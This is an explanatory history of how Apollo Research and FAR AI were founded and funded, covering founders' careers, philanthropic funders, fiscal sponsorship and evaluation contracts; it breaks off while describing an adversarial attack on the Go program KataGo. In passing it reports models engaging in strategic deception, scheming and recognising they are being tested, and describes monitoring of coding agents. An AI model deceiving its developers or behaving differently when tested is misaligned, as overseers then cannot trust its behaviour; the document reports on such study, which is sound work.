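# How Apollo Research and FAR AI were founded and funded

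## Apollo Research, FAR AI and the field they were founded in

Apollo Research and FAR AI study how advanced AI systems can fail or deceive people, and test AI models for the companies building them. FAR AI started in Berkeley, California, in July 2022, and Apollo Research in London in May 2023. Both relied at first on a small group of philanthropic funders who feared catastrophic harm from AI. FAR AI is still a charity, while Apollo Research became a company in 2026.

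### The two organisations in late 2026

Apollo Research works mainly on *scheming*, the field's word for an AI system secretly pursuing goals its developers never intended. Its *About Apollo* lists three lines of work for 2026: a science of how scheming arises, advice to governments, and a security product. The product, Watcher, monitors coding agents (AI systems that write and run software with little supervision) and can block a dangerous action or record it for later analysis. Apollo Research writes in a hiring notice that many organisations already use Watcher, but doesn't give a number.

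The company also tests new models before release. These tests, called *evaluations*, measure what a model can do or tends to do. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* has sixteen entries from August 2024 to July 2026: twelve for OpenAI releases, three for Anthropic's and one for Meta's. One of the Anthropic entries records that Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. By May 2026, evaluations had become the research team's second priority, after studying how training might produce scheming. The reason for this order, according to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), is that tests of today's models can't show what the next generation will do.

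Most Apollo Research staff work in London or San Francisco. *People Ops, Associate/Senior Associate (Expression of Interest)*, a mid-2026 job advertisement, gives a headcount of about 35 for London and the rest of Europe. The San Francisco office had three people in May and a target of ten or more by year-end, and Apollo planned to open a Washington office in June. In January, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its host charity to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

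Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September. His *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026) describes scheming models as a new kind of insider threat. On 16 November, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six people from Apollo would spend four months working inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to subvert the methods meant to align or control them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names three other outside assessors: METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

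FAR AI launched as the Fund for Alignment Research and now writes its name FAR.AI. It is a 501(c)(3) research nonprofit in Berkeley, according to its advertisement for a finance analyst. That status exempts a charity from US income tax and lets American donors deduct their gifts. FAR AI had more than 40 staff by May 2026, according to another advertisement, for a recruiter, so it was about the same size as Apollo Research in the middle of that year.

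FAR AI does a wider range of work than Apollo. Its researchers study adversarial robustness (whether a hostile input can make a model misbehave), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weak points). It tests models for developers before release and helps governments build technical skills. It also makes grants to other researchers, runs FAR.Labs, a shared office in Berkeley for people working on AI risk, and holds events. The news page *FAR.AI Staff* describes a February 2026 workshop in San Francisco, where roughly 25 researchers discussed how to detect deception by AI systems, and a policy conference that FAR AI first held in Washington in 2025 and repeated in 2026.

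### A field with few jobs

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Much of it concerns *alignment*, which means getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend. In 2021 the field was small, and its members disagreed about what the work should look like. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a report on sixteen months of grants by a charitable fund called the Long-Term Future Fund, illustrates the range. The fund paid for an abstract mathematical research programme on learning machines, theorems about when an AI system would seek power, experiments that steer a language model by altering its internal state, and a podcast.

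A newcomer who wanted to work on AI safety for a living had few places to apply, probably for ordinary reasons. Universities recruit researchers through PhD programmes, which require a supervisor, and few professors worked on the subject. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had safety teams, but these were small and favoured people with a record in machine-learning research. Governments barely hired, and Britain set up its AI Safety Institute only in November 2023. Some of these obstacles remain. The *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (cleverhack, 2026), a guide published on a personal website in November 2026, begins with the complaint that most career advice assumes the reader already has a PhD place, a company internship or a referral.

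Training programmes were one way into the field. The best known, MATS, pairs newcomers with experienced researchers who mentor them. It was originally called SERI MATS, after the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. In 2022, when the Long-Term Future Fund supported it, the programme lasted eight weeks. That was long enough for participants to do a first project and get some references, but the programme did not provide a job.

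People applied for personal grants, which paid them a stipend to do research without an employer, usually for some months or a year. The Long-Term Future Fund received about 35 applications a month in late 2021, 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. Not all of them concerned AI, since the fund backs anything that might improve humanity's long-run future. The fund approved half of the applications that passed an initial screening.

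These grants were often based on confidence in a particular researcher. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, recommended a year's stipend for the researcher Alexander Turner while disagreeing strongly with Turner's choice of research directions. He cited the quality of Turner's work and the fact that some of it had shown Habryka to be partly wrong. Unlike a university hire, a grantee had to find their own office, colleagues and payroll department. Habryka's rule of thumb for stipends was industry pay less 30 percent, though he added that self-employed people need 20 to 40 percent more than employees because they buy their own health insurance and handle their own administration.

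A small nonprofit removes much of that burden. It can put several people on one payroll, buy computing time in bulk, and sign a confidentiality agreement with an AI company that might hesitate to sign one with a lone researcher on a six-month stipend. FAR AI and Apollo Research are both organizations of this kind.

### Effective altruism and the main funders

Most of the early money came, directly or indirectly, from people close to effective altruism. The movement tries to work out, through evidence and argument, how money and working time can do the most good, and to direct them accordingly. Many of its members prioritize global poverty or farm animals. Others concluded that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that hardly anyone was working to prevent it. They began funding research and persuading talented graduates to change careers years before most governments took an interest.

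The largest funder was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, but the old name is still correct for grants made before then. AI was only one of its interests. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* lists the grant under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", and the same menu includes biosecurity, farm animal welfare and global health.

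Open Philanthropy's influence also extended well beyond the grants made in its own name. It supplied about 45 percent of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022, and Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund, worked for Open Philanthropy. Bergal disclosed this, and the fund was trying to become more independent. Support from both funders was therefore not two fully separate votes of confidence, though someone reading a list of an organisation's backers might count it that way.

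The other recurring funder is the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises rounds of grants. Most of the money belongs to Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype. Several evaluators each estimate how much good an extra dollar would do at each applicant, and SFF turns their estimates into recommended amounts by a method it calls the S-Process. Tallinn's wealth doesn't depend on Moskovitz's, so an organisation funded by both has two separate sources of money, though the two donors share many worries about AI.

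Funding on this scale was fragile. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had become one of effective altruism's biggest donors, collapsed in November 2022. At the end of that year, the Long-Term Future Fund raised its standards because less money was available across the field. Bergal and colleagues estimate that 28 percent of the grants from earlier in 2022 would not have met the new standards. FAR AI launched four months before the collapse and Apollo Research six months after it. When Apollo Research (2023) introduced itself to the public, it had some starter funding, was asking for more, and planned to hold off hiring until it had raised the rest.

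### Hosts, grants and companies

A new group in the United States that wants to accept charitable money can apply for its own tax-exempt status, which takes months and requires a board, accounts and annual filings. Or it can find a *fiscal sponsor*, an existing charity that takes the project in. Donors give to the sponsor, which holds the money and handles legal and administrative work, usually for a percentage. The project's leaders choose what to work on, but the sponsor is legally responsible for the funds. Apollo Research's sponsor was Rethink Priorities, a research charity with roots in effective altruism, so Apollo had 501(c)(3) status when it launched publicly. Such arrangements are common, and the Long-Term Future Fund also operated under one, inside a pair of charities called Effective Ventures.

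A project grant pays for a particular study, while the recipient of a *general support* grant can spend it on any of its work, including rent and salaries. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support*, for example, funds an organisation that works on evaluations, interpretability and governance, without tying the money to a single study. Young organisations value such grants because they can change their plans without asking the funder. However, if the funder declines to renew, the loss affects every part of the organisation.

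A *public benefit corporation*, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' interests. OpenAI's *Why OpenAI's Structure Must Evolve To Advance Our Mission* says that directors must also weigh the interests of other stakeholders, and that the form would let OpenAI raise capital on conventional terms. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Creating a PBC. What Does That Mean?* (2025) also presents the appeal to investors as the reason for OpenAI's change. The duty to the public is binding but weak, because in Delaware, where OpenAI planned to register its PBC, only shareholders can sue to enforce it.

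As a company, Apollo Research can offer its employees equity, which *Careers at Apollo* lists along with salary. FAR AI can't do this because it is a charity and has no owners.

### Founding lineage

An organisation's *founding lineage* is the record of where it came from and who has had a hold on it. It consists of:

- the people: who started it, and where they had studied, worked and met;
- the host institution, if there was one, that lent it a legal identity;
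- the first money, which decided that this group would exist and some other group would not;
- the later money, which decides what it can afford to do now;
- control: who sits on the board, who appoints them, and who owns any shares.

The founding and funding of Apollo Research and FAR AI matter more than they would for most research groups. Another laboratory can try to repeat a chemist's doubtful result, but the company that built an unreleased AI model decides who may examine it and on what terms, so outsiders mostly have to take the tester's word.

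Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's summary of the terms of the OpenAI pilot. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its public reports, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may describe how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo must keep private what it learns from talking to OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz agrees that it falls short of the promise, but welcomes both the pilot and the choice of assessors. Two months earlier, Apollo had warned in *Principles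 for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such arrangements "may not amount to much" without enough access, resources and influence on decisions.

A separate worry is that Apollo charges the companies it works for, generally at a market rate because it believes evaluators deserve fair pay. Under Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo refuses work where payment depends on the result, and work that would misrepresent its research. It takes no grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and it keeps any employee with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. These rules are sensible, but they don't cover a donor or investor who holds shares in a company that Apollo tests. Rules about single contracts also can't do much about the wish to win the next one, when one customer accounts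 for twelve of sixteen entries.

Apollo's published findings seem unflattering to the companies whose models it tests. It reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied, and that Meta's Muse Spark recognised that it was being tested at a higher rate than any model Apollo had seen before. But these findings come from system cards, the safety documents that companies publish about their own models, so the companies had some say in what was made public.

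FAR AI's announcement *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* links a diverse funding base to independence and research integrity. Having many funders protects both if the funders are independent of one another, and the history of the Long-Term Future Fund is a reason to check whether they are.

A tester whose clients are AI companies might be tempted to understate problems, while an adviser to governments might be tempted to overstate them if its backers fear catastrophe and it sells software to guard against it. Neither temptation makes a particular claim false, and Hobbhahn's testimony should be judged on its evidence. The first funding still matters because it came before any research. Funders who already believed that AI could be catastrophic chose which young researchers would get the chance to found an institution, and those institutions now brief legislators on how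 large the danger is.

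## What the founders did before

FAR AI named four leaders when it launched in July 2022, and now also calls Karl Berzins a co-founder. Four of these five were doctoral students or had just graduated. Apollo Research presented a team of eight in May 2023, with more varied backgrounds. Three had worked at Conjecture, a London start-up, and another, Jérémy Scheurer, came from FAR AI. The chief executive was still writing a doctoral thesis in Germany.

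### FAR AI: four academics and a manager

Adam Gleave, FAR AI's chief executive, came to AI safety from finance. In his CV, he lists two computer science degrees from Cambridge, two summers at the trading firm Jane Street and most of a year at GSA Capital, a hedge fund, where he invented a futures trading strategy that the firm used. In 2017 he moved to the University of California, Berkeley, for a PhD under Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. He was also part of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, according to the Foresight Institute's *Adam Gleave*. The centre, Russell's research group at Berkeley, studies how to build AI systems that act on what people actually want.

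Gleave did two internships at DeepMind during his PhD, both on reward models. A reward model is a program that learns to predict how people would score an AI system's behaviour, so that its scores can be used in place of theirs during training. In 2019, he and Jan Leike developed a way to evaluate these models, and in 2021, he and Geoffrey Irving studied whether the models can detect when their own predictions are unreliable.

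FAR AI's first projects grew out of this academic work. In a 2020 paper, Gleave and several colleagues trained opponents to beat game-playing AI agents. The opponents won by disrupting the agents' play rather than by playing well. When the Fund for Alignment Research advertised its first engineering jobs, one of the topics was finding similar weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. Within months, researchers including Gleave found a way to beat KataGo with play so weak that human amateurs could defeat it.

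Another advertised topic was writing reliable versions of algorithms that learn from human feedback. Gleave already helped maintain open-source packages for training AI agents, with more than 10,000 stars (a rough measure of popularity) on the code-sharing site GitHub. He had also advised junior researchers for years, and two of the thirteen former students listed in his CV, Pedro Freire and Lev McKinney, became research engineers at FAR AI.

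Ethan Perez had just finished a PhD at New York University, where he worked on language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Scott Emmons was a doctoral candidate at Berkeley. He co-wrote a 2022 paper on one of the software packages with Gleave, Russell and others. Claudia Shi was a doctoral candidate at Columbia University. The launch announcement is the main public record of Emmons's and Shi's positions at the time, and it gives only their universities.

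This background helps explain what the four set out to build. In the launch announcement, they wrote that many academic and independent researchers wanted more collaborators but had no institution or hiring process to find them through. That description also fit the four themselves. A doctoral student may have a good research idea and a generous fellowship, but usually can't employ three engineers. FAR AI's staff first supported its own four leaders, and the organisation was only starting to try this with two professors' laboratories.

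FAR AI's profile *Karl Berzins* describes him as a former head of strategy and acting chief operating officer at Advanced Navigation, an Australian robotics and navigation company. Before that, he was chief of staff at a software company in Berlin and spent three years in management at Swire. He has degrees in engineering and commerce from the University of New South Wales. He is now FAR AI's president, but the 2022 announcement doesn't mention him, and his profile gives no starting date.

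### Marius Hobbhahn's doctorate and his other education

Hobbhahn grew up in Nuremberg and spent eight years at the University of Tübingen. He earned bachelor's degrees in cognitive science and computer science, then a master's in machine learning, and in 2020 began a PhD with Philipp Hennig. He studied Bayesian machine learning, which tries to measure how uncertain a model's predictions are. The exact calculation is usually too slow for a large neural network, so he worked on faster approximations.

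This was ordinary academic research, and nothing in it led directly to an organisation that tests AI models for deception. Hobbhahn picked up that interest elsewhere, while still a doctoral student. Hobbhahn lists the steps on his website:

- a reading group on the basics of AI safety, and an introductory fellowship on *s-risks*, meaning risks of suffering on a vast scale;
- AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams carry out a first research project;
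- a 2022 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund for independent research;
- a part-time fellowship at Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI, from June 2022 to April 2023;
- MATS, in the winter of 2022–23.

Beth Barnes, who later founded the evaluation group METR, supervised his project at AI Safety Camp, a survey about *reflection mechanisms*, or procedures by which people might settle what they value. When Apollo Research launched, Barnes's team, then called ARC Evals, was already testing models for dangerous abilities. Apollo therefore had to explain in its launch announcement that it would concentrate on deception, while ARC Evals covered many dangers.

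Hobbhahn's mentor at MATS was Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher known for his work on *deceptive alignment*. A deceptively aligned model behaves well during training because this helps it get through, while it keeps some other goal. Hobbhahn says he researched this at MATS, and it became Apollo's subject a few months later. He also published technical posts at the time about how neural networks learn.

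He also worked with Epoch, co-writing *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) with five others. The paper measured how the computing power used to train AI systems had grown over the decades. It has little to do with deception, but it made his name familiar to people interested in the future of AI.

Hobbhahn also had some organising experience. He led a team of twelve that organised a doctoral symposium for 100 people, was president or vice-president of his university debating club, and founded a scheme to put newcomers to AI safety in touch with senior researchers. In spring 2023 he was still writing his thesis. Prospect gave his age as 27 shortly before the British government's AI summit that November, where he planned to argue for stronger regulation.

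### The group from Conjecture

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in late 2021 as a for-profit alignment research company. It raised about $10 million from venture capitalists and recruited heavily from effective altruism. Beren Millidge, Lee Sharkey and Dan Braun worked there before joining Apollo.

On paper, Millidge was the most established researcher of the eight, with more than forty publications by the end of 2022. After earlier degrees at Oxford and Edinburgh, Millidge completed a PhD in machine learning and computational neuroscience at Edinburgh in 2021, then returned to Oxford as a postdoctoral researcher. According to the MRC Brain Network Dynamics Unit's *A warm welcome to Beren*, that research aimed to merge the two fields to understand how intelligence works in brains and, eventually, in machines. In 2022 Millidge also worked for Verses, a Los Angeles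 AI laboratory, and in September became head of research at Conjecture, managing four researchers and two interns.

Sharkey started out in medicine. He studied neuroscience at Cambridge and began clinical training in London, but gave it up to work for the World Health Organization (WHO). He helped set up a study of the Ebola virus in Sierra Leone in 2015 and later coordinated the WHO's guidelines on treating cancer pain. His CV dates his change of career to mid-2017 (Sharkey, 2021). He took a master's degree in data analytics at Glasgow, then studied neural computation at master's level in Zurich, and his CV lists no doctorate.

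Sharkey was interested in monitoring AI systems before Apollo existed. By 2021 he had a grant of $44,668 from the Long-Term Future Fund to study how to monitor an AI agent's internal processes continuously, so that people could keep it under control. Among other things, he wanted to know whether an agent might develop its own goals during training. This project would fit into Apollo's plans for 2023. After the grant, he joined Conjecture as a research engineer, according to MATS's *Lee Sharkey*.

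Braun was an engineer with a mathematics degree from Wollongong and an honours degree in computer science from Sydney, where he won the University Medal. His jobs before Apollo included building sports betting models, developing software for the card game bridge at NukkAI, and researching interpretability at Conjecture, according to his *About me*. He had also played poker and bridge.

The three knew one another's work well. In late 2022 they published *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, with no other co-authors. It was an early report on a problem in interpretability. Researchers would like to understand a neural network by finding out what each neuron responds to. But a network seems to store more features, or recognisable concepts, than it has neurons, by spreading each feature across many neurons. Researchers call this *superposition*. A single neuron may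 then respond to several unrelated things, which makes it almost useless as a label for any one of them.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network trained to undo this mixing. It learns to rebuild the first network's internal activity from a long list of possible features, with a penalty for using many at once. If the method works, each feature stands for something a person can recognise. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge also co-wrote a longer Conjecture paper that year, *Interpreting neural networks through the polytope lens*, with Black as first author.

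Apollo said in its launch announcement that it was continuing an existing approach to superposition and starting on a new one. The existing approach was very probably this one, so about half of Apollo's first research programme came with its staff from a venture-funded company, and the other half matched what Hobbhahn had studied at MATS. Apollo also said that it could start with an unusually large team because many of its members had worked together before. The three from Conjecture are the clearest example.

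Five of Apollo's eight starting members have no known connection with Conjecture, and neither Sharkey nor Braun gives a date or reason for leaving the company, so it would go too far to call Apollo a breakaway. Millidge left Conjecture the month Apollo launched, helped Apollo with fundraising, direction and hiring, and had left by July to start another company. Apollo described the parting as friendly.

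Less is on record about the others. The Org's profile of Mikita Balesni lists earlier work as a machine-learning engineer, a visiting research post at the University of Tartu in Estonia, and safety research at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which gave MATS its original name. Balesni was a MATS scholar under Owain Evans and helped discover the *reversal curse*, in which a language model that has learned that A is B often fails to work out that B is A. Apollo's early posts give only the new jobs of Chris Akin, chief operating officer, and Lucius Bushnaq, interpretability researcher.

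### Jérémy Scheurer, from FAR AI to Apollo

Scheurer is the only direct link between the two founding teams. He took a master's degree in computer science at ETH Zurich and then worked with Perez on using written criticism to train language models. FAR AI's launch announcement lists this method among its own research results, although the papers show that the attribution is slightly more complicated.

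The first paper, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022), came out in April, three months before FAR AI's public launch. It began with a weakness in the usual way of teaching models what people want, in which a person looks at two answers and says which is better. This is quick, but it gives the model very little information. A written comment such as "this leaves out why she was angry" gives it much more.

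They first gave a model its own summary of an online post, along with a person's criticism of it, and asked for twenty revised versions. They then chose the version closest in meaning to the criticism, using a program that turns texts into lists of numbers and compares them. Finally, they trained the model further on the chosen versions so that it would write better summaries without being criticised first.

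The resulting model used criticism of only 100 posts and did about as well as people. Evaluators preferred its summaries to human ones 51 percent of the time, with a standard error of 5 points. But the human summaries were those Reddit users had written for their own posts, which is not a very demanding standard. The researchers also did not train a competing model on comparisons of the same 100 posts. FAR AI described the method as a "data-efficient alternative" to learning from human comparisons, which was a reasonable hope in July 2022, but there was little evidence for it.

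All six authors gave NYU as an affiliation, and none gave FAR AI. Scheurer was listed first and Perez last, which in this field usually means that Perez supervised the work. Gleave dates his job at FAR AI from January 2022, so the organisation may have existed in some form when the paper appeared. Still, the work began as an NYU project, and one of FAR AI's founders later brought it to FAR AI.

The affiliations had changed by March 2023, when *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) listed Scheurer at both NYU and FAR AI, and Perez at NYU, FAR AI and Anthropic. Two other authors, Jun Shern Chan and Tomasz Korbak, also listed FAR AI. Two months later, Apollo introduced Scheurer as a member of its starting team, although he would not arrive for "a few months". He used to work with Perez at FAR AI, according to the page *Jérémy Scheurer*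 on FAR AI's website.

The second study was also much bigger. The team hired experienced annotators to write criticism of 5,000 posts, and spent $40,000 on collecting the data and having people judge the results. With the larger sample, the earlier method of choosing the best revision did no better than picking one at random, probably because many different people wrote the new criticism, while the researchers had written all the earlier criticism themselves. Asking a language model whether a revision had followed the criticism worked somewhat better, beating a random choice 56 percent of the time.

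The annotators also wrote new summaries, which evaluators preferred to the Reddit users' own 72 percent of the time. Compared with these new summaries, the method reached human level only when combined with learning from comparisons. Scheurer and colleagues don't say who paid the $40,000, but the difference between the studies illustrates fairly well what FAR AI's founders thought individual researchers were missing.

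It is less clear whether FAR AI ever paid Scheurer's salary. In both papers, he and Chan thanked Open Philanthropy for funding the research. Open Philanthropy had recommended a grant of $110,000 to Scheurer personally for independent alignment research. He seems to have been one of the academic and independent researchers FAR AI was designed for, with a desk at one institution, collaborators at another and his own funding.

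Apollo Research worked on a different problem from FAR AI, and Scheurer's change of job doesn't make it an offshoot. But he had a leading role at Apollo. In an advertisement for jobs starting in autumn 2023, Apollo named him and Balesni as the two people leading its evaluations, with guidance from Hobbhahn. He is still on its staff in 2026.

### The thirteen careers side by side

The table below gives each person's position at the founding. A dash marks a gap in the public record, so the person may still have had a degree, job, training or grant.

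| Person | Organisation | Degree | Earlier employer | Training programme | Personal funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Gleave | FAR AI | PhD, UC Berkeley, 2022 | GSA Capital; internships at Jane Street and DeepMind | — | Open Philanthropy fellowship |
| Ethan Perez | FAR AI | PhD, New York University | — | — | Open Philanthropy and National Science Foundation fellowships |
| Scott Emmons | FAR AI | PhD candidate, UC Berkeley | — | — | — |
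| Claudia Shi | FAR AI | PhD candidate, Columbia | — | — | — |
| Karl Berzins | FAR AI | Engineering and commerce, New South Wales | Advanced Navigation; Berlin software company; Swire | — | — |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Apollo | PhD candidate, Tübingen | Epoch (part-time) | AI Safety Camp; MATS | Long-Term Future Fund; Emergent Ventures |
| Lee Sharkey | Apollo | Master's, Glasgow; further master's study, Zurich | World Health Organization; Conjecture | — | Long-Term Future Fund, $44,668 |
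| Beren Millidge | Apollo | PhD, Edinburgh, 2021 | Oxford; Verses; Conjecture | — | — |
| Chris Akin | Apollo | — | — | — | — |
| Lucius Bushnaq | Apollo | — | — | — | — |
| Dan Braun | Apollo | Honours degree, Sydney | NukkAI; Conjecture | — | — |
| Mikita Balesni | Apollo | — | University of Tartu (visiting) | MATS | — |
| Jérémy Scheurer | Apollo | Master's, ETH Zurich | New York University (visiting); FAR AI | — | Open Philanthropy, $110,000 |

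Five of the thirteen had received personal funding from Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund. Gleave and Perez received fellowships, which support students who already have a university and a supervisor. Hobbhahn, Sharkey and Scheurer received grants for independent research, though Hobbhahn was a doctoral student at the time. Emergent Ventures also gave Hobbhahn a grant to explore what Bayesian machine learning could do for AI safety.

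Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund had close ties to each other and links to the people they funded. Gleave was one of the fund's managers from February 2020 to January 2022, and the fund may have decided on Sharkey's grant during that time. Hobbhahn reviewed articles for Open Philanthropy.

Open Philanthropy filed Scheurer's grant under "growing and empowering the EA community", even though it was for technical AI research. This suggests that the funder was investing in Scheurer's career as much as in the experiments. Such a grant let a funder form a view of someone like Scheurer, for fairly little money, before they joined a new organisation.

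The pattern may instead reflect a shortage of funders. So few paid for AI safety work before 2023 that almost anyone who did it outside a company or a normal academic post had to apply to one of these two. A past grant may therefore show only that a person had been in the field for a while, not that a funder had picked them out to run something. With five known cases and no list of rejected founders to compare them with, it's hard to tell the two explanations apart.

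### Training programmes or doctorates?

None of FAR AI's five founders is known to have taken part in MATS, AI Safety Camp or a similar training programme. Four of them trained in ordinary doctoral programmes at well-known universities. Gleave spoke at MATS in January 2023, half a year after FAR AI's launch.

Gleave seems to think the academic route is a good one. His online biography lists a 2020 careers guide that focuses on graduate school and a 2024 essay titled *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*. "Early-career" fits the four researchers, who were all students or recent graduates in 2022, but not Berzins, who had already held senior posts in business.

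The story is partly true of Apollo. Of the eight, only Hobbhahn and Balesni are known to have been MATS scholars, and only Hobbhahn is known to have taken part in AI Safety Camp. The true numbers may be higher, especially since so little is public about Akin and Bushnaq. On the present record, more of the starting team came from Conjecture than from MATS. Millidge had completed a doctorate and held a postdoctoral post, and Sharkey had previously had a career in public health.

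"Apollo almost certainly would not have happened without MATS," Hobbhahn writes of the training programme in its *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*. He explains that founders have to know and trust one another, and that MATS let people follow each other's work and find out whether they got on before committing to a joint project.

That page exists to attract applicants, so MATS had reason to choose a flattering statement. Hobbhahn also credits his university, saying in the Tübingen AI Center's *Meet our Alumnus* that he learned many of the foundations of his current work there. But his account of MATS is specific, and it could be true even if some of the founders weren't scholars, because a programme like this also brings in mentors, speakers and collaborators. Sharkey, for instance, co-wrote a paper on sparse autoencoders that MATS lists among its fellows' research, although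 it came out in September 2023, after Apollo's launch.

Hobbhahn may have found some of his colleagues through MATS. Millidge, Sharkey and Braun had already come to trust one another during months on the same research at Conjecture. Scheurer had learned to do research with Perez in New York and at FAR AI. Apollo could start with eight people because it combined a few existing working relationships, only some of which came from MATS.

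## How each organisation was set up

FAR AI grew out of one doctoral student's plan to hire a few engineers, and changed its main purpose within eighteen months of its public launch. Apollo Research started with eight people and a detailed research plan, but had not decided whether to become a charity or a company.

### The Language Model Safety Fund

In 2021 Ethan Perez was finishing his PhD at New York University and wanted other people to work on his ideas. He advertised for interns on the Alignment Forum, a website where AI safety researchers post their work. The interns would start in early 2022 and work remotely, full-time, for $70 an hour. Each project would take four to eight months and, he hoped, end in a paper with the intern as first author.

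One of his suggested projects was on *inverse scaling*, where a language model gets worse at some task as it gets better at predicting text. Bigger models usually do better at almost everything, so a task where they do worse might point to a problem that will grow. Work on the idea continued after the internships, and by the time FAR AI launched, it was running a public competition to find such tasks. According to FAR AI's *2023 Alignment Research Updates* (2023), Ian McKenzie and others found only a few. Outside researchers then found that performance on many of these tasks fell as models got bigger but recovered in still larger ones.

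Open Philanthropy dates its first support for Perez's projects to October 2021. The money was for equipment and the salaries of four engineers, whom Perez would hire and supervise. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, lists the recipient as the Language Model Safety Fund. Open Philanthropy lists a grant for the same purpose and the same amount to the Fund for Alignment Research. These are almost certainly two entries for one grant, which makes the Fund for Alignment Research a later name for Perez's project.

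The project also kept the same host, Players Philanthropy Fund, a charity in Maryland. In its grant round for the first half of 2022, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) recommended general support for the Language Model Safety Fund and listed the charity as the recipient of the money. That summer, FAR AI named the same charity as its fiscal sponsor in a job advertisement titled *Operations Manager*. It's unclear how Perez teamed up with Adam Gleave, Scott Emmons and Claudia Shi, but Gleave's start date of January 2022 suggests they were working together well before the launch.

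FAR AI does not appear to be a spin-out of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, although some company-information websites describe it as one. The launch announcement doesn't mention Redwood, and the early grants trace back to Perez in New York. In the 2022 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended separate grants to Redwood and to the Language Model Safety Fund, and Redwood received its grant directly.

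### "A technical team as a service"

When the Fund for Alignment Research (FAR AI) introduced itself in July 2022, it compared its plans with those of an existing charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI). It described BERI's offer as "operations as a service" and its own as "a technical team as a service". BERI mostly hired people whom its partners had asked for, whereas FAR AI would find, train and manage its own engineers and assign them to partners' research. For example, a professor who already had a programmer in mind could go to BERI, but a doctoral student who needed a programmer and didn't know any would do better with FAR AI.

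FAR AI expected to work mainly with individual researchers, whereas BERI worked mainly with whole laboratories. FAR AI also planned to be more selective than BERI, choosing the research it considered most promising if more people wanted its engineers than it could serve.

The service was free at first, funded by general support grants. Later, FAR AI planned to charge heavy users at cost, and to help them raise the money if their existing grants didn't cover it. It also hoped to train people, since many of its staff were junior and wanted a way into the field.

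In the summer of 2022 FAR AI had the equivalent of six full-time staff. Its four core partners were its own four leaders. FAR AI said in *Operations Manager* that it chose them because their research was exciting and their needs differed, which would test the model in a range of situations. But people who run a service are unlikely to turn down its free engineers, so working with them was a weak test of whether anyone else wanted the service. The trials with the laboratories of Jacob Steinhardt at Berkeley and David Krueger at Cambridge would have been a better test, but FAR AI doesn't seem to have published the results.

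The leaders and other staff divided recruitment, purchasing and invoices between them until they could hire an operations manager. Under the agreement with its sponsor, FAR AI could not employ people directly, so it offered engineers contracts of six to twelve months at $50 to $100 an hour. The operations manager would also be a contractor, and either side could end the contract with 30 days' notice. FAR AI raised the possibility of direct employment once it became an independent legal entity.

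That entity was FAR AI, Inc. It existed by October 2023, when Pour's notes to the podcast interview *Scaling AI safety research w/ Adam Gleave* linked to a page for donations to it. FAR AI therefore stopped being only a sponsored project within roughly its first fifteen months.

### The attack on KataGo

FAR AI's best-known early result came from searching for weaknesses in the Go program KataGo, one of the topics in its launch advertisement. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, capture each other's stones by surrounding them, and score the territory they control. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning, and it usually also searches ahead through possible continuations before choosing a move.

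Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. Go programs like KataGo learn by playing against themselves, but this one played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of each game. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, rather than assuming that its opponent would choose moves the same way it did. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but they did not use its internal weights.

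A program that starts from random play loses every game against a champion and has little to learn from. The researchers therefore first matched the attacker against a weaker version of KataGo from partway through its training. Whenever the attacker won often enough, they switched to a stronger version, and later they let KataGo search further ahead.

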